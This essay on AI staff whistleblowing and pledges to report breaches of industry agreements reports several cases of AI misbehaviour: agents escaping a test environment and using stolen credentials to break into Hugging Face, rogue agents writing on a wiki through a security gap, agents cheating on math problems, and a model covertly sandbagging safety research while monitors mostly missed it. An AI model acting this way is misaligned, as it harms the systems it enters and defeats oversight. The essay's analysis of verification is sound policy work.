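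Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone. That month OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the incident appears to have alarmed people inside and outside the laboratories, who wanted government-backed checks that any slowdown was real and applied to every company.

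The list is long relative to the technical staff of the leading companies, who number only in the thousands by an estimate that Scher cites, although some signers do other jobs or work elsewhere. But it is poor evidence of how many employees would report their employer, because signing a statement that their company's leaders have also signed carries little risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers also asked the government to act, without promising to do anything themselves.

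No group of AI company staff is known to have adopted a reporting pledge or published a draft of one. The closest proposal is Scher's, in which employees would regularly sign statements that their company is doing no forbidden research. But signing would not commit employees to report a secret project they discovered afterward. The company could also pick signers who knew very little. The protein designers' 2024 pledge was for scientists who use AI in biology, not for the staff of AI companies.

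### The White House accord

A reporting pledge has to name an agreement. The most obvious candidate is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models.

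1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

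The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the measures, and that such measures sometimes fail. For example, OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

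The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The auditor is the only outsider in the four layers, and it sends its reports to the board of the company it audits. No layer lets one company check another. Trump was also considering creating a ten-person AI safety committee.

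An employee would find it hard to say that a company had broken the accord. Any employee could find out whether the board had set up its committee, but people can honestly disagree about whether a control is good enough, and none of the four layers limits training. The standards that the companies draw up at their meetings might be more exact than the accord, and a pledge would work better if it named one of them.

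Companies can also weaken a voluntary standard later. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments even as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October, two days after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

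OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, and it did not link their dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). When the three published a letter about their dismissals on 8 October, OpenAI had not said publicly what each of them had done.

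Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. All three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

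In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) connect the dismissals to the accord, arguing that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. All three help AI whistleblowers, and they rely on the researchers' account of why they lost their jobs, which OpenAI rejects.

Both sides could be partly right. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, and he could still have told METR something that a company policy forbade. Nobody can judge this without seeing the policy and the messages. The case is also weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for reporting violations, because the researchers say they stayed within their jobs and do not claim to have gone outside the company against its wishes.

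The dismissals are stronger evidence of how uncertainty can discourage reporting. An OpenAI engineer who reads both accounts still doesn't know what it is safe to tell an outside evaluator. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", and that fear could keep people from talking to an auditor even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals. OpenAI had also dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

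### A model reporting pledge

A pledge for AI staff could be short. The wording below is an illustration, and the numbers in it are open to argument.

1. I will report breaches of the training standard attached to this pledge, which my company accepted on the date shown.
2. I will report if what I see in my work gives me reasonable grounds to believe that a breach has happened or that someone is planning one. I need not be certain, and I will not search records that my job does not cover.
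3. I will report in writing to the company's internal controls team and its board committee, then to its outside auditor, and then to the government agency named in the attachment. I may skip anyone I have good reason to think is involved.
4. I will make my first report within 3 days. If I have no satisfactory answer 7 days later, I will go to the auditor within another 3 days. If the auditor has not acted after 14 days, I will go to the agency.
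5. I will describe what I saw and say where the records are. I will not hand over models, code or training data, or reveal security details that the recipient does not need.
6. My promise takes effect once 30 per cent of the company's technical staff have signed. An independent organisation will keep the names secret and publish only the number.

Attaching a dated standard to a pledge means that signers would notice if the company later weakened the standard. The standard should describe breaches that an employee can recognise. The draft treaty's *Article X* has a useful list, including concealed chips, undeclared data centres and false declarations.

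A narrow list also partly answers the objection that reporting pledges would make people less frank at work. Managers may stop writing down their doubts if they think a colleague has promised to pass them on. Under this pledge, staff would report a false declaration but not an argument about whether a model is safe. People would still be somewhat less frank, since a manager planning to go near the limit would probably tell fewer people.

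The pledge does nothing about breaches that no employee has noticed. According to Fortune, Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

Reporting inside the company first gives it a chance to correct an honest mistake. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which internal reports take priority, but going outside is reasonable if nobody responds. But an internal report also warns a dishonest company, so the deadlines for responding have to be short.

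Confidentiality contracts are a more serious obstacle, because an employee's private promise can't cancel a contract with an employer. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would partly address this by protecting people who tell the government, or someone inside the company, about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive that protection. But Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, so a report to a private auditor might fall outside it too. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed the bill.

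Existing law does little to protect staff who act on this pledge. Most American protections for private employees cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and breaking a voluntary accord is not in itself illegal. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects safety disclosures only when the danger could exceed 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. An undeclared training run might not meet that threshold.

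The company should therefore sign as well. It could promise in writing that its confidentiality agreements do not apply to reports under the pledge, and list what staff may tell the auditor. The "Right to Warn" signers wanted similar assurances. Korbak had permission to talk to METR but says he lost his job over how he did it, which shows why the list matters. A company that had signed the accord would find it awkward to explain why its staff could not tell the auditor about a breach.

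Companies would be more willing to agree if the pledge protected their trade secrets, and its fifth clause uses the limit that Baker and colleagues suggest for reports to a foreign verifier.

An employer might also keep signers away from sensitive work, which is the main reason to hide their names. Suppose a manager picks 20 people for a secret training run without knowing who has signed. If 10 per cent of the staff have signed, the chance that the team includes no signers is about 12 per cent. If 30 per cent have signed, the chance is below 0.1 per cent (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). Real managers would do better than chance, because they know their staff and can read the names on public statements, but they still could not be confident of having avoided every signer.

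Keeping the list secret is difficult. The work-stoppage proposal identifies no risk-free way to confirm a work email address without the employer noticing. A lawyer could instead look at each signer's payslip in person, which would be slow but would leave no trace on the company's computers. The 30 per cent threshold is also a drawback, because someone who sees a breach before enough people have signed has not yet promised anything. But the threshold applies to each company separately, so staff at OpenAI would not have to wait for staff at xAI.

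People might keep such a pledge without being paid to. Beri and Baker found that at least 87 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers they studied seemed to have partly moral motives, and only four used a process that could have paid them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes research suggesting that a duty to report may be enough when people find an unlawful act morally offensive, and that offering money may even be counterproductive. Beri and Baker still think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. An undeclared training run may not offend anyone, though, because it can look like missing paperwork. A pledge might at least remind signers that declaring a run matters.

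### An engineer sees an undeclared training run

Suppose the six companies agree to tell their auditors in advance about any training run they expect to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Each declared run receives a number that staff can look up. An engineer at one of the companies maintains the software that assigns chips to jobs, and she has signed the pledge along with 30 per cent of her colleagues. Five days into a job, she notices that it is using 50,000 chips, is due to last 40 days and has no declaration number.

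She can estimate its size from the schedule. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the whole job performs 5 × 10¹⁹ a second. Forty days is about 3.5 million seconds, so the total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The run would need no declaration only if the true figure were more than 40 per cent below her estimate.

There are innocent explanations. The chips might be used to answer customers' questions or to run many small experiments under one label, or somebody might have forgotten to enter the number. The engineer doesn't have to rule these out before she reports, and she shouldn't open the project's code to try. Her report can consist of the job's label, the number of chips, the dates, the missing number and where the schedule is stored, none of which reveals how the model works.

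| Day of the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | The engineer notices the job |
| 8 | Last day for her report to the controls team and board committee |
| 15 | Last day for the company to answer |
| 18 | Last day for her report to the auditor |
| 24 | The run passes 10²⁶ operations |
| 32 | If the auditor has not acted, she goes to the agency |
| 40 | The run ends |

If the controls team finds a valid declaration on day 10, the matter ends there. If it tells her the run is exempt but won't say why, she reports the run to the auditor, who can compare the job with the company's declarations. The auditor then has about six days before the run passes the limit. If the pledge had given the company 30 days to answer, her report might not have reached the auditor until day 41, after the run had finished.

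The board committee may do nothing even after the auditor confirms the breach. The accord has no penalties, and a government agency could not punish the company merely for breaking a voluntary promise, though it might act if the company had told investors that it declared all its large runs. The standard should therefore also require the auditor to notify the other five companies. They have the strongest reason to respond, because they may be holding back only in the belief that their rivals are doing the same.

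Few people see the chip schedule, so the company could probably work out who had reported the run. If it dismissed the engineer a month later for mishandling information, outsiders would find that as hard to judge as the OpenAI dismissals. Before submitting her first report, she could give the organisation that holds the list a digital fingerprint of the report, which would prove its date without revealing its contents. The company could still dismiss her, but she could show that she had written the report before it accused her of anything.

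## What carries over from weapons scientists to AI staff

An engineer who notices an undeclared training run would be in a much better position than Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Her company would have broken a promise to its competitors, and her government might have no reason to hide the breach. She could hire a lawyer, resign or talk to a journalist. If the run were part of a secret military project, she would lose most of these advantages.

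Nearly all the evidence from weapons programmes is about states hiding something from other states, so it applies mainly to secret government AI projects and only loosely to companies. The table shows whether each difference between AI staff and weapons scientists makes reporting by AI staff more or less reliable.

| | Company breaking an industry agreement | State running a secret AI project |
|---|---|---|
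| Clarity of the rule | Less reliable for safety thresholds, more for computing limits | The same, if staff know the rules |
| Physical traces | Less reliable, though company records may help | Less reliable |
| Moral alarm about the work | Probably more reliable | Unclear, because the state can choose its staff |
| Freedom to resign, travel and publish | More reliable | Little difference |
| Pay and equity | Less reliable | Little difference |
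| Secrecy | More reliable | Little difference |
| Trusted recipient | Somewhat more reliable | Little difference |

### Rules and traces

The ban on biological weapons is less clear than it looks, because it lets states grow dangerous germs to develop vaccines. Still, a scientist asked to make plague harder to treat can tell that something is probably wrong. A safety threshold for AI, by contrast, can be unclear even to people who have seen all the data.

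Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

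METR, the non-profit evaluator, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought in early November that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

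Crossing that threshold broke no agreement. But if an industry agreement had banned acceleration above a factor of two, an honest employee could not have said in August whether Anthropic was complying. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's own estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. A breach of a limit on computing would be much easier to spot, because an engineer can estimate a job's size from the chip schedule.

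AI work leaves fewer physical traces than weapons work. In North Korea, inspectors could estimate from samples when the government had separated plutonium. A trained model is a file, and once someone deletes the file and the logs, the chips hold no residue to sample.

While the logs exist, though, they can be excellent evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August, the chips allocated to those models fell by 59.2 per cent. The chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. A company with records this detailed could easily show an auditor whether a reported job had taken place. The example also shows why insiders matter. They knew which models were running, whereas a power meter outside the building might not have detected the switch, because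 total chip use in the workloads OpenAI analysed barely changed.

### What staff risk by speaking

AI staff express alarm about their work far more openly than weapons scientists could. In the comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and Will Yager of Anthropic compares AI to splitting the atom. Both criticise their own industry under their own names, and many of their bosses signed the same statement.

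This alarm probably makes them more willing to report, but a company could also use it to excuse a violation. Gao adds that no individual actor is willing to stop alone. An employee who believes this may conclude that a company that keeps its promises will lose to one that doesn't. Soviet scientists heard a similar argument when they were told that the Americans were cheating too.

Staff at AI companies can usually leave and speak under their own names, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, while Pasechnik had to wait for a trip abroad. But the most worried employees may resign before they see a violation, and what they know soon goes out of date. A government could also take away the freedom to leave and speak by moving the work into a classified project, vetting everyone on it and controlling their travel.

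Owning shares in their employer gives AI staff a reason to stay silent that few weapons scientists had. Kokotajlo risked only his own shares, but a report can also cost an employee's colleagues money. If 500 colleagues each held $1 million in shares and the news cut the share price by 10 per cent, they would lose $50 million in total. Even a colleague who agreed with the report might resent it. A stock market listing could help a little, because staff could sell some of their shares. It would also give them another place to report, a securities regulator, which may take action if a company misleads investors about its safety commitments.

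Breaking a company's confidentiality rules can end a career, but it is not treason. Companies also let outsiders see more than weapons laboratories do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, and then published a conclusion less reassuring than the company's own. The Soviet Union gave no outsiders that kind of access to Biopreparat.

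However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, but it might well apply to an employee's evidence of a violation too.

METR also only partly solves the problem of whom to tell. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but its access depends on the company's permission. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It cannot protect an employee who talks to it or force a company to produce documents.

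Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena from Congress would not help an engineer whose own government was running the secret project. She would need to report to someone abroad, and no international body yet has the job of receiving such reports. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI have called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. If governments created one, it could also receive reports.

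### Automation and the number of witnesses

As AI does more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a violation. The most important figure here is the smallest number of people who could carry out a large training run in secret, and no company has published it.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which is different from AI doing 80 per cent of the research. METR also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

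A company that works twice as fast may keep all its staff and do more work. Speed still reduces the chance of a leak, because staff have half as long to report a secret project that finishes in half the time.

Google DeepMind was more cautious about its progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

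The 88 per cent is a share of code changes and doesn't measure how many people are involved. Suppose a project makes 1,000 changes a week, and 880 of them involve a person. If each person handles ten of those changes, the project has 88 potential witnesses, but if each supervises enough AI agents to handle a hundred, it has only nine. The figure also doesn't show whether the person steering a change knows what the whole project is for.

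According to OpenAI's figures, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. Before June, agents had worked fewer total workdays than humans. People still set priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

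If an agent's day of work were equal to a researcher's, a project that once needed 200 people could manage with about 49. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting in a year, the chance of exposure within a year under the leak formula would be about 5 per cent instead of 18. If the project also took half as long, the chance would be about 2 per cent. The real reduction is smaller for now, because agents still need a lot of help.

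OpenAI also found that researchers were asking colleagues for less help. Posts to one of its main technical support channels had declined, and one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. This probably means fewer witnesses, because someone who helps fix an experiment learns that it exists, even if they work on another team.

AI agents may next replace the people who watch training runs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents handled 79 per cent of these checks in OpenAI's November results. They completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

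Forecasts differ on how much AI research will be automated. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that AI could do nearly all of Anthropic's internal research by the end of 2027. Owen (2026) writes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that early evidence points to "No". OpenAI now talks about people and AI working in "tandem", but a government trying to keep a secret would have a strong reason to use as few people as possible.

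Automating AI research would not remove all the potential witnesses, because the research would still need people to build and run data centres, supply chips and electricity, and manage what the machines do. The remaining researchers may also make better witnesses, because someone who supervises fifty AI agents sees more of a project than someone who writes one small part of the code.

This reply works best for a new data centre built in secret. It is weaker if a government uses an existing one, because an electrician there would notice nothing new. It is weakest for research into better training methods, some of which needs only a handful of chips. Much as with a few hidden bombs, the few people who know the purpose of such a project would mostly be officials and senior researchers who had chosen to run it.

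Scher and colleagues warn that rapid feedback loops in AI development could make an agreement impossible to monitor well. An agreement made while companies still need hundreds of researchers would at least begin with many insiders who could report violations.

### AI systems that refuse and report

If AI agents replace human witnesses, developers could train the agents to refuse to help with a violation and to report it to a named recipient. Unlike human staff, the agents would have no relatives for a government to threaten and no shares to lose.

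AI agents that refuse to work on an undeclared run could be more valuable than agents that report it. The company would have to give the work to people, which would take longer and bring back the human witnesses that automation had removed.

An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that agents will sometimes report misconduct. As Сизов (2026) describes in *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*, researchers gave 100 agents a series of mathematical problems. When one found a loophole, cheating spread, and the group "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes. Some agents checked the fake proofs, warned others and complained to the organisers. Eventually 24 agents were objecting and 14 were cheating. When the objectors got no support, they used a tool meant for reporting software faults.

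By that count, 62 of the agents did neither. The agents could also check a proof for themselves, but an agent working on a training run may see only part of it. A dishonest manager could split the job into tasks that look harmless, as the Soviet programme did with its staff.

Reporting channels for AI agents already exist. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covered a new hotline in September. According to Сизов, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, designed a channel for agents that are allowed to read web pages but not send messages. The agent puts its report in the address of the page it requests. A second service accepts reports from both people and agents.

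Both are meant mainly for reporting misconduct by other agents, and the first depends on a gap in security. Rogue agents had used the same trick to write messages on a wiki. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI put much tighter restrictions on the environment where it trains models. Closing such gaps is sensible, but it would also cut off an agent trying to report the company. A permanent line to an outside auditor would be safer, provided the company could not read or block the messages.

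The greater weakness is that whoever controls a model can retrain it. A company could train the refusal out of its own model, and a government could do the same with a downloadable one. The arrangement would therefore work best against a team deceiving its own company, or a customer using somebody else's model. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself. An agreement could also treat removing an agent's duty to report as a violation, but inspectors would still need a technical way to check which model was running.

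False reports would be a serious problem because agents run so many sessions. If a company ran 200,000 agent sessions a day and one in a million wrongly reported a violation, its auditor would receive 73 false reports a year. If the company committed a real violation once in ten years, the auditor would face about 730 false reports for each real case.

Agents' reports would also be less independent than they looked. Fifty copies of one model might misread a document in the same way, and their fifty reports would be little more evidence than one, like the many reports that came from Curveball alone. A competitor could plant a misleading document to cause such an error. The copies could also all miss the same violation.

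Training a model to judge its employer also risks teaching it to secretly spoil work it disapproves of. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent when the same kind of work was described as capabilities research. The model did not say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop, which OpenAI linked to the model's ethical doubts. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects other cases in which models acted covertly for apparently well-meant reasons. Secret sabotage would make AI harder to control, and an auditor would learn nothing from it. An open refusal, with a reason that people can check, avoids both problems.

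The safest version would leave very little to the model's judgement. The software agent that assigns chips could refuse any job above the agreed size that had no declaration number, and send the auditor the job's label and dates. This rule would produce few false reports and reveal no trade secrets. A secret state project would never install it. A company that had installed it could still disable it, but an engineer would have to make the change and would know what it was for, unless an AI agent made the change instead.
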